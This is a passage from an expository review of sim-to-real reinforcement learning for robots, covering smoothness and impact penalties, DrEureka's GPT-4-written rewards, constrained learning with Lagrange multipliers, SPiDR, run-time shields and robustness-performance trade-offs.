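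Some penalties apply only above a threshold. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), the impact penalty starts at 1,100 newtons, and another applies when a foot near the ground moves up or down faster than 1.5 m/s. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (2025) combines a small penalty on energy with a fixed deduction whenever a torque leaves its permitted range. Penalties with a threshold resemble the well-matched penalty in the bend example, which was zero wherever the car was safe. By contrast, *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) penalises the square of every foot force, so a four-legged robot loses some reward just by standing.

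Bogdanovic and colleagues used a more selective penalty on a one-legged hopping robot:

k · |target angle at step t − actual angle at step t + 1|²

The robot receives no penalty for a fast movement if its joints reach their targets by the next step. A penalty on the distance between the target and the current angle would discourage all movement. All six policies compared on the real robot hopped on the first attempt. However, this count excludes policies whose controllers were too weak to hop or stiff enough to become unstable. The paper also reports no hardware test of the same policies without the penalty.

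Engineers can also smooth the commands with a filter after the policy chooses them. According to *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026), filtering significantly weakens the robot's response to disturbances. The paper describes penalising changes in action as the prevailing approach for four-legged and humanoid robots, but notes that the penalty needs manual tuning to balance smoothness against task performance.

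### DrEureka: a reward with and without safety instructions

*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) used the language model GPT-4 to write rewards for the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot that had to run forward at 2 m/s. GPT-4 wrote several candidates as code. The system trained a policy on each in simulation, and GPT-4 revised the rewards based on the policies' scores.

One prompt specified only the robot and its target speed. Another added a safety instruction, which called for steady movement, little change between actions, an upright torso about 34 centimetres above the ground, and smooth leg movements within the joints' limits. Without the instruction, the final reward was

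exp(−(v − 2)² / 2) − 0.25 · |change of action| − 0.25 · |rotation speed|

With the instruction, it was

exp(−|v − 2|) · exp(−5 · height error) · exp(−5 · tilt) · L · exp(−0.1 · |change of action|)

Here v is the forward speed, and L is 1 while every joint stays within its limits and 0 otherwise. The researchers then ran the policies on a 5-metre track. The table shows the average results, including some for policies also trained with domain randomisation.

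| Reward | Randomisation in training | Speed on the robot (m/s) | Distance on the robot (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no safety instruction | None | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4, safety instruction | None | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| GPT-4, safety instruction | Designed by people | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| GPT-4, safety instruction | Chosen by GPT-4 from tested ranges | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| GPT-4, safety instruction | Chosen by GPT-4 without any ranges | 0.09 | 0.31 |
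| Designed by people | Designed by people | 1.32 | 4.17 |

The two policies trained without randomisation come closest to isolating the effect of the reward, because they shared the same robot, learning algorithm and training settings. In simulation, the policy without safety terms reached 1.83 m/s, compared with 1.70 m/s for the policy with them. But the faster policy had learned to drag three feet and a hip along the ground, and on the real robot it fell on its face at the starting line. Adding the safety terms lowered the simulated speed by 7% but produced a policy that could run on the real robot.

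This result is weak evidence about smoothness penalties, because both rewards had one. By the published formulas, an action change of size 1 subtracts 0.25 from the reward that failed, but lowers the successful reward by at most 10%. The successful reward also penalises poor posture. If the torso sinks by 10 centimetres, the reward falls by about 40% however fast the robot runs, so the robot no longer benefits from dragging a hip. The posture penalty is the more likely explanation for the different outcomes, although the rewards also differ in how they score speed and whether they add or multiply their terms.

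The comparison also uses only one final reward from each prompt. Ma and colleagues trained each policy with three random seeds, which shows how much results vary between training runs but not how much they would vary if GPT-4 wrote new rewards. A fairer test of the safety instruction would use many rewards generated from each prompt.

Randomisation mattered at least as much as the reward. To choose the randomisation ranges, the researchers first tested the safety-instructed policy in simulators with one altered property at a time, such as friction or motor strength. GPT-4 then chose narrower ranges within those where the policy still worked. The 16 resulting configurations averaged 1.66 m/s. When GPT-4 chose ranges without this information, 15 of 16 policies moved so dangerously that the researchers counted their speed as zero, and many triggered the motors' power protection. These policies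 had trained on the same safety-instructed reward, but its smoothness and posture terms did not compensate for the badly chosen randomisation.

GPT-4's design reached 1.66 m/s and the human design 1.32 m/s, but this lead is not evidence that GPT-4 wrote a better reward. When both rewards were used with the randomisation designed by people, the speeds were 1.35 m/s for GPT-4's reward and 1.32 m/s for the human one, a difference well within the variation between runs. Training with the human design also had to cover a range of speeds, while the test used only one.

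The results were different in a second task, in which a robot hand rotated a cube for 20 seconds. The human-designed reward penalised torque and mechanical work, and gave no extra reward for rotation faster than 0.25 radians per second. GPT-4's reward did not penalise torque or work, and it kept rewarding faster rotation, though less and less. On the real hand, GPT-4's policies turned the cube by 4.67 radians on average, against 3.24 for the human design, but they held it for only 16.3 seconds on average, while the human-designed policy never dropped it. The randomisation also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the effort penalties, but it does show that a less cautious reward can score higher on hardware while failing more often.

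### A forestry machine that switched between extremes

A heavy hydraulic machine responds much more slowly than a small electric robot. In *Sim-to-real transfer of active suspension control using deep reinforcement learning*, Wiberg, Wallin and colleagues (2023) trained policies for a six-wheeled forestry vehicle that weighs up to 31 tonnes and can raise or lower each wheel. They measured delays of 0.2 to 0.7 seconds for the throttle, 0.2 to 0.5 for the steering and 0.1 to 0.2 for the suspension. Each policy chose a new action ten times per second in simulation, so it could issue seven throttle commands before the first took effect.

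The basic reward was progress towards a target multiplied by factors for moderate speed, correct heading, even pressure on the wheels and little sideways tilt. The speed factor reduced the reward above 0.8 m/s. Policy A, trained on this reward alone, learned to switch its commands rapidly between their extremes (bang-bang control), so limiting speed evidently does not prevent abrupt commands.

The other policies trained with an added penalty on the squared change in each command, weighted 0.01 for throttle and steering and 0.05 for each suspension arm. Commands ranged from −1 to 1, so fully reversing the throttle subtracted 0.04 from the reward, and fully reversing all six arms subtracted 1.2. The vehicle could earn at most 0.8 per step for progress, so the penalty discouraged violent suspension movements far more than throttle switching.

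The researchers also trained two of these policies with sensor noise, simulated delays and a short record of past observations, which could help them learn how long the machine takes to respond. They tested all four on flat ground, placing a target 25 metres away, either straight ahead, to the left or to the right.

| Policy | Penalty on changing commands | Delays and noise in training | Targets reached on the machine |
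|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | Usable position data for one run only |
| B | Yes | No | 1 of 3 |
| C₁ | Yes | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| C₂ | Yes | Yes, with further training on rough ground | 3 of 3 |

Policy A scored highest in simulation, even when the researchers added noise and delays to the test. On the machine, its score dropped sharply, and the researchers could hear the hydraulic motors struggling to build up and release pressure. Policy B kept more of its simulated performance, but its path still wobbled. Policies C₁ and C₂ drove smoothly towards the target, and C₁ lost the least performance between simulation and the machine.

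Policies A and B both trained under ideal conditions, so comparing them isolates the effect of the penalty. The comparison suggests that the penalty helped, but it rests on a single drive straight ahead, because a satellite positioning fault made Policy A's left and right turns unusable. The further improvement in C₁ and C₂ came from training with delays and noise. No policy was trained with the delays but without the penalty, so the experiment does not show whether a policy trained with delays still needs a penalty.

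Wiberg and colleagues scored every policy on the basic reward, without the penalty. During some runs the machine shook and its motors pulsated, but the score did not reflect either problem because no term in the reward covered them.

### Softer rewards for real flight

For drones, Konstantaropoulos, Rehberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots*, published two versions of one reward, one for experiments in simulation and one for real flight. Their policy controls six-rotor drones of many shapes, including asymmetric ones with tilted rotors. The part of the reward for staying at the right position depends on the error e in metres:

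simulation: 3 · exp(−5e²) + 6 · exp(−12e²)

real flight: 3 · exp(−3e²) + 4 · exp(−6e²)

An error of 20 centimetres lowers the original reward term by 2.8 points and the relaxed one by only 1.2. The researchers also relaxed the terms for velocity and rotation, and raised the weight on change of action from 0.1 to 0.5. Relative to the loss from a 20-centimetre error, the penalty for a given change of action became about 12 times as large, compared with the fivefold increase from the weight alone.

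Konstantaropoulos and colleagues explain that the original reward rewarded the policy too strongly for removing small errors in simulation. They found that the softer reward was important for reliable flight. When three real drones followed a looping path, the average position error was 0.13 metres for a conventional flat design, 0.15 for a symmetric design with tilted rotors and 0.21 for an asymmetric one. In simulation, the policy trained on the original reward had an average error of about 0.08 metres on the drones it kept in the air.

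These numbers do not measure the effect of the softer reward, because the policies for real flight also trained with sensor noise and delayed measurements, and the paper gives no flight results for the original reward. The simulated figure also averages over many random drone shapes, while the real-flight figure covers three.

### Hard landings and the simulator's contact model

Impact penalties address a different error, the simulator's crude model of a foot striking the ground. Bogdanovic, Khadiv and Righetti (2021), in *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Robust Locomotion using Demonstrations from Trajectory Optimization*, trained the four-legged robot Solo8 to hop and bound in two stages. In the first stage, the policy learned to copy a computed movement. Its reward already penalised targets that the joints could not reach, as the successful hopping robot's reward had. But on the real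 Solo8, these policies stood still, shook or landed violently.

The second stage added penalties on large contact forces and rapid torque changes. Bogdanovic and colleagues explain that a policy can hop well in simulation by using hard landings that exploit the contact model. After this stage, the robot hopped and bounded reliably, even on a soft mattress with small blocks on it. When the researchers dropped it from 1 metre, the estimated impact force barely exceeded that of its regular half-metre hops.

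The second stage also rewarded the robot for doing the task rather than for copying the demonstration, added a reward for good posture, started the robot in more varied positions, and varied the ground's height by up to 5 centimetres and its friction between 0.5 and 1.0. Varied ground height alone could teach a robot to land softly, because the robot cannot know exactly when its feet will touch down. The impact penalty may plausibly have caused the soft landings, but the experiment does not separate its effect from those of the other changes.

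### Removing one penalty at a time

An ablation, which removes one part of a system and repeats the test, avoids this problem. *Acrobotics* (2025) reports ablations for a four-legged robot on an obstacle course adapted from the Barkour benchmark. Removing the penalty on torque or the one on change of action reduced performance substantially, while removing the penalty on torque changes or the one on joint acceleration made no real difference.

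The penalties on torque changes and joint acceleration were probably too weak to matter. The weight on torque changes was a million times smaller than the weight on change of action, and the weight on joint acceleration was only 2.5 times the torque-change weight. Different units may offset part of this gap. For example, if torques change by 10 newton-metres per step and actions by 0.1, the squared torque change is 10,000 times larger, but its penalty is still only a hundredth as strong. The ablation therefore shows only that this particular torque penalty had no effect, not that torque changes are harmless. It also measures how well the policy completes the course, not how much performance it loses between simulator and robot.

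*Gait in Eight* (2025) reports that adding penalties to a reward for following a commanded velocity halved falls during training at the same target velocity. The experiment removed the penalties together, so the result doesn't show which of them prevented the falls. The method trains a four-legged robot directly on hardware, where each fall can cause damage. The paper also compares filters. Without one, the policy achieved a high return but fell more often. A simple low-pass filter reduced falls, and an adaptive filter gave a compromise between the two.

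Designers of humanoid robots have sometimes moved towards fewer penalties. *BeyondMimic* (2025), a method for copying human movements, keeps only three: for exceeding joint limits, for changes of action and for collisions between the robot's own parts. It describes these as critical for transfer to hardware, but avoids others because they could make the robot copy the movements less accurately.

### When the penalty misses the simulator's error

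Effort and smoothness penalties do little to make up for other errors in the simulator. In *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*, As, Tirumala and colleagues (2026) trained a remote-controlled race car to park at a chosen spot, penalising both the size of its commands and how much they changed. The car succeeded in simulation but often overshot the spot on the real track, because the simulator did not model drifting accurately and a car can slide even when its commands are smooth. A heavier penalty might have slowed the car enough to avoid this, but they did not test other weights.

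In a separate experiment with a Go1, As and colleagues limited the forward speed commands in training to 0.5 m/s, instead of the usual 1.5 m/s, to leave room for later learning on the robot. They report that the policy was less robust on hardware. They restricted the commands rather than penalising speed, but the result shows a risk of training at low speeds, because the policy gets less practice at recovering from fast or unstable movement.

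The number of randomised simulators used in training also affected transfer. Go1 policies trained in 128 simulators scored about as well in simulation as those trained in 8,192, but they were less stable and earned much less reward on the real robot. Two studies with the same penalty could therefore reach opposite conclusions about transfer because one used more simulators.

### Rewards revised after failures on hardware

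Researchers often choose a penalty after watching a robot fail. Bogdanovic and colleagues introduced the penalty on unreachable targets after rapid commands caused problems in their first experiments, and Konstantaropoulos and colleagues adopted the softer drone reward because it worked better in real flight. This is sensible engineering, but it means that tests on the hardware shaped the penalty. Success on the same machine shows that the designers fixed a problem they had already seen, and is weaker evidence that the penalty would help with new ones.

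This objection applies less to DrEureka, because GPT-4 revised its rewards using only simulated results. Even so, the researchers wrote the safety instruction knowing how a healthy Go1 should stand and move. They also chose the best policy, which ran at 1.83 m/s, after testing all 16 randomised policies on the real robot, so the average of 1.66 m/s is the fairer figure.

Ma and colleagues also tested this best policy on artificial grass, on a pavement and with socks on the robot's feet. It matched or beat the human-designed policy in each case. These conditions were not used in writing the reward, so they test generalisation better than the original track does. But both policies had trained with randomisation and with rewards that penalised poor posture and abrupt actions, so we cannot tell from these tests how much the penalties contributed.

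## Safety limits instead of penalties, and whether they hold after a change

Engineers often choose a robot's penalty weights by hand, sometimes after watching the robot fail. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead sets a limit on unsafe behaviour, and the training algorithm adjusts the penalty until the policy meets it. But the algorithm checks the limit only in the training conditions, so the policy can exceed it when conditions change. This has happened in simulations of driving and diabetes care. Policies have stayed within their limits more reliably when training left a margin for the simulator's errors, or when a separate program checked each action before it took effect.

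### How a limit sets the penalty weight

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the reward separate from a cost c, which measures unsafe behaviour at each step. If J(π) is a policy's expected return and C(π) its expected total cost, the problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where d is the limit. A common way to solve it uses a Lagrange multiplier λ, a number that converts cost into lost reward:

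L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ · (C(π) − d)

Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, point out that with a fixed λ this is ordinary reinforcement learning. The term λd is then a constant, so the best policy is the one that maximises r − λc, a cautious reward with penalty weight λ. The difference is that a constrained algorithm changes λ after each round of training:

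new λ = max(0, λ + η · (measured cost − d))

Here η is a step size. The penalty grows while the cost is above the limit and shrinks while the cost is below it. In one experiment, Rabiei and colleagues trained a simulated drone to stay on one side of a boundary, with d = 0.025 and η = 0.02. If the drone spent 12.5% of its time over the boundary, λ would rise by about 0.002 per update. If the drone never crossed, λ would fall by 0.0005 per update.

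If unsafe behaviour earns extra reward, the policy returns to it as λ falls and the penalty shrinks, until the measured cost settles near d. Training therefore tends to use up the whole allowance and leave no margin for a change in conditions.

Constrained algorithms also still need tuning. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) found that the results of two standard ones, RCPO and PPO-Lagrangian, varied a lot with the step size η.

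### Speed limits and crash limits

The designer can turn a speed limit into a cost by setting c to 1 in every step where the robot exceeds the limit and to 0 otherwise. With d = 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the robot is allowed to exceed the limit in 2.5% of steps on average. Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks for testing constrained algorithms, includes velocity tasks of this kind. Kwon and colleagues used the velocity task for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, and tightened its speed limit from 3.0 to 2.0.

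Unlike a squared speed penalty, this cost is zero at every speed below the limit. With a limit, behaviour also depends less on the rest of the reward. In the bend example, a penalty weight of 0.036 made the car drive at 13.9 m/s. If the designer doubled the reward for speed and kept the same weight, the car would go back to 21.0 m/s, the fastest it can take the bend on a dry road. With a speed limit of 14.0 m/s, the algorithm would raise λ to compensate, and the car would still drive at about 14.0 m/s.

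A limit can also apply to the outcome people care about, such as crashes. Suppose the cost in the bend example counts crashes and the limit d is zero. In training, where the grip is always 0.9, the car can meet this limit at 21.0 m/s. It then crashes in 40% of the test runs, the same as without a limit, because the constraint has no effect when the dangerous conditions never arise in training.

A speed limit is easier to keep in new conditions than a crash limit, since a car has fairly direct control over its own speed. But the designer has to know that 14.0 m/s is slow enough, and a car that never moves also complies. A crash limit describes the goal better, but whether the car can keep it depends much more on the physics and the surroundings.

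### Policies that were safe only in training

Early experiments showed that safe behaviour can over-specialise just as driving skill can. In *Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2020) introduced PGDrive, a driving simulator that builds random road maps from blocks such as curves, roundabouts and junctions. To test safety, they scattered obstacles on the roads, counted each collision and let the car drive on. They trained some policies with a fixed penalty for crashing and others with a Lagrange multiplier and a limit of 3 collisions per episode.

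With few training maps, policies trained with the limit and with the fixed penalty both had a low cost on those maps and a high cost on new ones. More training maps narrowed this difference. The cost on new maps was around 50% lower with the limit than with the fixed penalty, so adjusting λ helped but did not prevent over-specialisation. Li and colleagues took the fixed penalty from their standard reward, and a better-chosen one might have done as well as the limit.

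They also found that policies trained with a wheel friction of 0.6 generalised better than those trained with 1.0. This would make sense if policies trained on a slippery road learn to keep some grip in reserve, but they did not investigate the reason.

In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) studied a simpler case with a fixed penalty and no safety limit. An agent on a grid of 25 squares earned 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 1 for stepping into lava. Agents that performed perfectly on their training grids still walked into lava on new ones, although only the layout had changed. A standard agent did so even after training on 1,000 grids.

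In the most detailed recent test, *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) built a simulator in which a policy recommends insulin doses and meals to a patient with diabetes. Patients differ in how strongly they respond to insulin and how quickly they absorb it, and the policy cannot observe these differences directly. Kwon, Lamp and Feng trained policies with eight constrained algorithms for three kinds of treatment and three age groups. They trained each policy on one patient and then tested it on nine others.

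The researchers measured time in range, which is the share of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and a risk index that counts low glucose as especially dangerous. They give a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5 as examples of the safety limits. On the training patients, seven of the eight algorithms met both on average:

| | Training patients | Unseen patients |
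|---|---|---|
| Time in range, seven algorithms | 83% to 89% | 74% to 78% |
| Risk index, seven algorithms | 3.3 to 4.8 | 5.7 to 6.6 |
| Time in range, PCPO | 37% | 39% |
| Risk index, PCPO | 20.3 | 20.0 |

All seven algorithms broke both limits on unseen patients. The eighth, PCPO, had almost no generalisation gap, but only because it was already failing in training.

The fall was so large partly because the test was severe. A policy trained on one patient has no chance to learn how patients differ, and the evaluation episodes lasted seven simulated days instead of one. The algorithms also constrained a cost function designed for training, which correlates with the clinical measures but is not identical to them. But because seven different algorithms failed in the same way, the problem seems to be checking safety only on the training patient, rather than any one method of enforcing the limit.

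### Training to a stricter limit

A designer who knows how far safety could deteriorate can compensate by setting a stricter limit in training. Rabiei and colleagues calculate the necessary margin for a drone whose training simulator leaves out part of the physics. In the simulator, the drone instantly takes on any tilt the policy commands. In the fuller model, a separate controller has to tilt the drone, which takes time.

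Their cost counts the steps in which the drone is outside the safe area. If the expected count per episode is at most δ, the chance of leaving the area at all is also at most δ, because every unsafe episode contains at least one unsafe step. For the fuller model they prove that

chance of staying safe ≥ 1 − δ − L · (e₀ + βD) / (1 − α)

L measures how strongly an error in tilt affects the drone's movement, and e₀ is the tilt error at the start. α is the fraction of the error that remains after each step, β is the extra error caused by a change of command, and D is a bound on the total change in the commands over the episode. Suppose the last term is 0.03 and the designer wants the drone to stay safe in 95% of flights. The training limit δ must then be 0.02 instead of 0.05. If the last term exceeds 0.05, no training limit can guarantee the target.

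The formula also supports penalising abrupt commands, as designers of walking robots do. Smoother commands reduce D, so the drone loses less safety when the fuller model replaces the simpler one. A speed penalty does not directly reduce D, because a fast drone can hold a steady tilt.

In simulated tests from 100 starting points per controller, the drone crossed the boundary only with slow, weakly damped controllers, which also had the largest tilt errors. Rabiei and colleagues could not isolate the effect of smoother commands because the policy's commands and the drone's movement influence each other. Their training limited the share of unsafe steps to 2.5%, which is looser than the theorem's limit on the total number of unsafe steps, so the proof does not strictly cover the experiment.

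### SPiDR: counting uncertainty as a cost

Usually nobody knows how large the margin should be, and a uniformly stricter limit restricts the robot even where the simulator is accurate. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) adds a margin that depends on the situation. It starts from domain randomisation with an ordinary limit, which requires the average cost over many randomised simulators to be at most d.

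They show with a small example why this isn't enough. Suppose one state earns reward but also counts as unsafe. A bold action leads there 55% of the time in every simulator and 60% of the time in reality, while a careful action leads there 50% of the time in the simulators and 55% in reality. If the limit is 55%, training selects the bold action, which earns more reward and just meets the limit in the simulators. In reality, the careful action would still have met the limit, but the bold action breaks it because it leaves no margin for the simulators' error of 5 percentage points.

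SPiDR adds the margin in four steps:

1. At each step of training, the policy picks an action in one randomised simulator, as usual.
2. Several other randomised simulators, with different friction or mass for example, predict the next state from the same state and action.
3. The method measures their disagreement u(s, a), which is the variance of the predictions, added up over all the quantities that describe the state.
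4. It replaces the cost c with c + κu, where the weight κ sets the degree of pessimism, and trains the policy to keep this larger cost below the original limit d.

On the bend, simulators with grips of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 would give matching results at 13 m/s, because the car stays on the road in all of them. At 16 m/s their results would differ, because the car slides off at a grip of 0.4. The extra cost would therefore start at about 14.0 m/s, where the real danger starts. But if every simulator had a dry road, none of them would show this danger, and MOPO's networks can fail in the same way.

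With a Lagrange multiplier λ, the policy in effect trains on the reward r − λ(c + κu). MOPO always subtracts its uncertainty penalty from the reward, but in SPiDR λ can fall to zero when the total cost is well below the limit, and uncertain situations then carry no penalty.

The guarantee adapts the simulator-error bound to cost. If the added cost κu is at least γ/(1 − γ) · L times the largest error of any simulator, for every state and action, then a policy that meets the limit with this cost included also meets the original limit in reality. The error is the distance between a simulator's prediction of the next state and the real outcome, and L is the most that the expected future cost can change when the state changes by one unit.

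Nobody can check this condition before using the robot, because it involves the real physics. As and colleagues prove that disagreement can serve as an upper bound, with high probability, if the real system is close to the randomised simulators and κ is suitable. L must also be finite, which is hard to justify near an obstacle, where a millimetre can separate a near miss from a crash. The theorem does not cover performance.

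SPiDR did better in experiments than these assumptions might suggest. It met the limit in all six simulated tasks with altered physics, while ordinary domain randomisation met it in none. In three tasks that tested how many simulators to compare, SPiDR stayed within the limit with eight or more. Using up to 32 simulators added little to the training time.

As and colleagues then ran tests on two real robots: a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal without hitting tyres, and a four-legged Unitree Go1 with limits on its joint angles. They trained five policies per method and ran each one five times on the car or ten times on the Go1. SPiDR kept both robots within their limits on average. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation stayed within the limits in simulation but exceeded them by a wide margin on the real robots.

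As and colleagues found that caution also improved the car's performance. The SPiDR policies drove more slowly and stopped at the goal, while the others often overshot it and scored lower. A similar race car had overshot its parking spot even with penalties on effort and abrupt commands. SPiDR has no explicit speed penalty, so the car slowed down because the simulators gave different results for fast driving.

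On the Go1 robot, SPiDR and domain randomisation lost a similar amount of performance between simulator and robot, so the added safety caused little visible extra loss. SPiDR completed every trial without a fall. RAMU, an earlier method for robust constrained learning, followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, though the researchers used its default settings and did not tune it for this robot.

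This comparison is cleaner than most of the hardware tests of smoothness penalties, because SPiDR changes only the cost in the training method. But it covers only two robots and doesn't show what would happen far outside the randomised range, such as on ice or with a broken motor.

### Checking actions at run time

A run-time check, often called a shield, leaves the trained policy as it is and intervenes when an action looks dangerous. Kenton and colleagues tried an early version on their lava grids, training a classifier to recognise actions that led straight into lava. If the agent chose such an action on a new grid, the classifier blocked it and the agent tried its next choice. This reduced catastrophes, as did averaging the value estimates of nine separately trained agents. But with more than 100 training grids, the agent with the classifier reached the goal less often than an ordinary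 one, probably because the classifier blocked too many safe actions.

In a simplified version of the video game CoinRun, combining five agents made no significant difference. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because of the timing of the danger. On a grid, the agent can still avoid the lava at the last step, but in CoinRun it cannot turn back once it has jumped. When the five agents had trained on only 10 levels, disagreement among them did help to predict a fall one step ahead. It helped less at ten steps ahead, when a warning would have been more useful.

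For this reason, later shields predict an action's consequences further ahead. In the diabetes study, Kwon and colleagues trained a model to forecast a patient's glucose up to two hours in advance and to adapt to each patient from recent measurements. The shield forecasts the result of each of the policy's most likely insulin doses and makes the policy less likely to choose a dose that would take glucose out of range. Its lower threshold is 80 mg/dL, although the clinical limit is 70.

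The difference of 10 mg/dL allows for forecasting errors. If the model overestimates glucose by more than 10 in at most 5% of cases, any dose that passes the check keeps glucose at or above 70 with a probability of at least 95%. The whole system has no such guarantee, because the shield makes risky doses less likely but does not forbid them. It also stops forecasting when glucose is between 60 and 80, where small errors had led it to recommend sugar repeatedly.

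The shield produced the largest gains in time in range for patients with type 2 diabetes and an insulin pump, at 14 percentage points with PPO-Lagrangian and 13.5 with an algorithm called CPO. Averaged over all eight algorithms, the gain was 7.8 points for these patients, 4.5 for type 1 diabetes and 4.4 for type 2 without a pump. With the shield, CPO met both example limits on unseen patients in the two groups with a pump, and narrowly missed the risk limit for type 2 without a pump.

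A simpler shield with fixed rules often made matters worse. It responded to high glucose with a large dose of insulin, which pushed glucose too low, and then recommended food, which raised it again. The forecasting shield avoided most of these swings, but it did little for PCPO because it can only choose among the actions the policy proposes. All the patients were simulated, and the forecasts could fail after an unannounced meal or during illness.

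### Adaptive shielding outside the training range

The robot study by Kwon and colleagues combines a shield with a change to the training objective. The robots had to reach goals, press buttons, push objects or drive in circles while avoiding hazards. Gravity, friction, mass, inertia and damping changed between episodes, and the policy could not observe them.

During training, the method adds a safety term between −1 and 0 to the estimated value of each action. The term is lower where the policy's likely actions lead to high future costs. Because the term is bounded, its weight is easier to set than that of a penalty on the raw cost. The term is also zero for policies that never break the limit, so unlike a speed penalty, it doesn't change which of those policies is best.

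When the robot is in use, the shield works as follows:

1. If no hazard is near, the policy acts freely.
2. Otherwise, the policy proposes several actions, and a model predicts the next state for each. The model adjusts to the current physics using the robot's recent movements.
3. The shield accepts an action only if the predicted distance to every hazard exceeds the safe distance by 2Γ. The margin Γ comes from the model's recent prediction errors and should cover 98% of them.
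4. The robot carries out one of the safest accepted actions, or the least dangerous action if the shield accepts none.

The margin grows when the model's predictions get worse, which makes the robot more cautious. Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most δ + ε(1 − δ), where δ is the 2% of errors that the margin fails to cover and ε is the share of steps in which no acceptable action exists. If ε is 5%, the bound is 6.9%, so a robot that often has no acceptable action gets little protection.

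In training, the physical parameters ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 times their normal values. The test used values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5 times normal, and more obstacles. Across the four task types, the full method combined high returns with few violations. Two of the competing methods also had few violations but much lower returns, and the others were erratic. The competing methods had the advantage of receiving the true physical parameters as inputs.

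The HalfCheetah task is the most direct test of a speed limit after a change in physics. The robot's friction, body lengths and motor gearing varied between 0.7 and 1.3 times normal in training, and between 0.4 and 0.7 or 1.3 and 1.6 times normal in testing. The method again achieved a better balance of return and violations than RCPO, which was given the true parameters, but the robot may still have exceeded the limit at times.

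The detailed results within the training range are less impressive. The navigation tasks allowed no violations, but RCPO had them in 0.6% to 2.5% of steps. Adding the safety term and a shield that considered ten actions lowered the violation rate in four of the eight combinations of robot and task and raised it in the other four. With PPO-Lagrangian as the base, the rate fell in seven of the eight. Each result averages only three training runs, so many of the differences may be noise. The shield also increased the computing time per episode by 5% to 45%, which could matter on a robot that has to react quickly.

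### Which protection suits which change

On the bend, a stricter limit works if the designer knows how far the grip can fall, but it slows the car even on a dry road. With an uncertainty cost such as SPiDR's, training can find a safe speed without the designer calculating it, provided some of the simulators model a slippery enough road.

A run-time check could slow the car only when the road is slippery, but it has to detect the loss of grip while the car can still brake. If the first sign of ice is the car sliding mid-bend, the check comes too late, and only a margin set in advance would have helped.

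## What caution costs, and when it makes transfer worse

A safety margin set in advance protects a car from ice it cannot detect in time, but it also slows the car on every dry bend. How serious this is depends on which of three things the car loses.

The loss may be a real trade-off, meaning that no single policy is best both in training and in the new conditions. On the bend, a car that cannot observe the grip does best at 21.0 m/s on the dry road and at 14.0 m/s across all three surfaces, so no fixed speed is best for both. A grip sensor would remove this conflict, so a trade-off that is real for one policy may not exist for another that observes more.

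The training score may also fall without the policy losing anything useful. A penalty lowers any return that includes it, even if the car drives exactly as before. A policy can also score lower in a simulator because it no longer uses a trick that works only there. DrEureka's safety terms, for example, slowed the simulated Go1 slightly but removed a gait that failed on the real robot.

Finally, the cautious policy may do at least as well in both settings, so nothing is lost. For a small racing robot described below, a penalty on violent steering left simulated performance unchanged and made the robot usable on real ground.

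### Trading ordinary performance for the worst case

Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, analyse real trade-offs by giving each policy π two scores:

P(π) = expected return if the designer's model is right

R(π) = expected return under the least favourable model in the uncertainty set

They then look for the policy that maximises a weighted sum of the two:

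w · P(π) + (1 − w) · R(π)

The designer ignores the uncertainty when w = 1 and plans only for the worst case when w = 0. A policy is Pareto efficient if no other policy with the same worst-case score has a higher ordinary score. Xu and Mannor prove that every efficient policy maximises the weighted sum for some w between 0 and 1. When only the rewards are uncertain, a finite set of policies contains an optimal one for every w, and their algorithm finds the whole set in one pass. The designer can then see the full range of compromises before choosing one.

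A speed penalty fits neatly into this scheme. If driving at speed v may cause hidden wear of up to kv² per step, the worst-case reward is r − kv², and the weighted sum is the return on

r − (1 − w) · kv²

This is a speed penalty with λ = (1 − w)k. Raising λ from 0 to k moves from no caution to full worst-case planning, and raising it further can only lower both scores. The first reductions in speed also lose the least ordinary return per unit of v² avoided, because a policy trained with weight λ loses at most λ of ordinary return for each unit it avoids.

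Xu and Mannor give the example of a machine that wears out. At each stage, the operator either replaces it at a known cost or keeps it running at a cost that becomes more uncertain as the machine ages. The policy that ignores this uncertainty has an expected total cost of 16.79 and a worst-case cost of 29.28. The most cautious policy has an expected cost of 18.76 and a worst-case cost of 25.68. Full caution therefore raises the expected cost by about 12% and lowers the worst-case cost by about the same percentage.

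They also tested the policies on 300 random draws of the running costs, centred on the expected values. Policies tuned to the expected costs did best on average but worse on a measure that gives large costs extra weight. Caution can therefore be worth some loss in average performance, even when the designer's model is right on average, if the designer cares more about bad outcomes than average ones.

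Uncertain transitions, such as a change in grip, are harder. On the bend, a little caution doesn't help, because slowing from 21 to 18 m/s loses speed and the car still slides off on both slippery surfaces. Xu and Mannor also show that the best compromise may depend on how the agent reached its current state. In their example, an agent at a junction chooses between a safe action worth 5 and a risky one worth 8 if the model is right and 4 in the worst case. It can arrive by a route on which the model predicts the junction, or by one on which the model predicts a different ending worth 10. Each cell gives the return if the model is right, then the return in the worst case.

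| Route to the junction | Safe action | Risky action | Better choice with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted by the model | 5, 5 | 8, 4 | Risky (12 against 10) |
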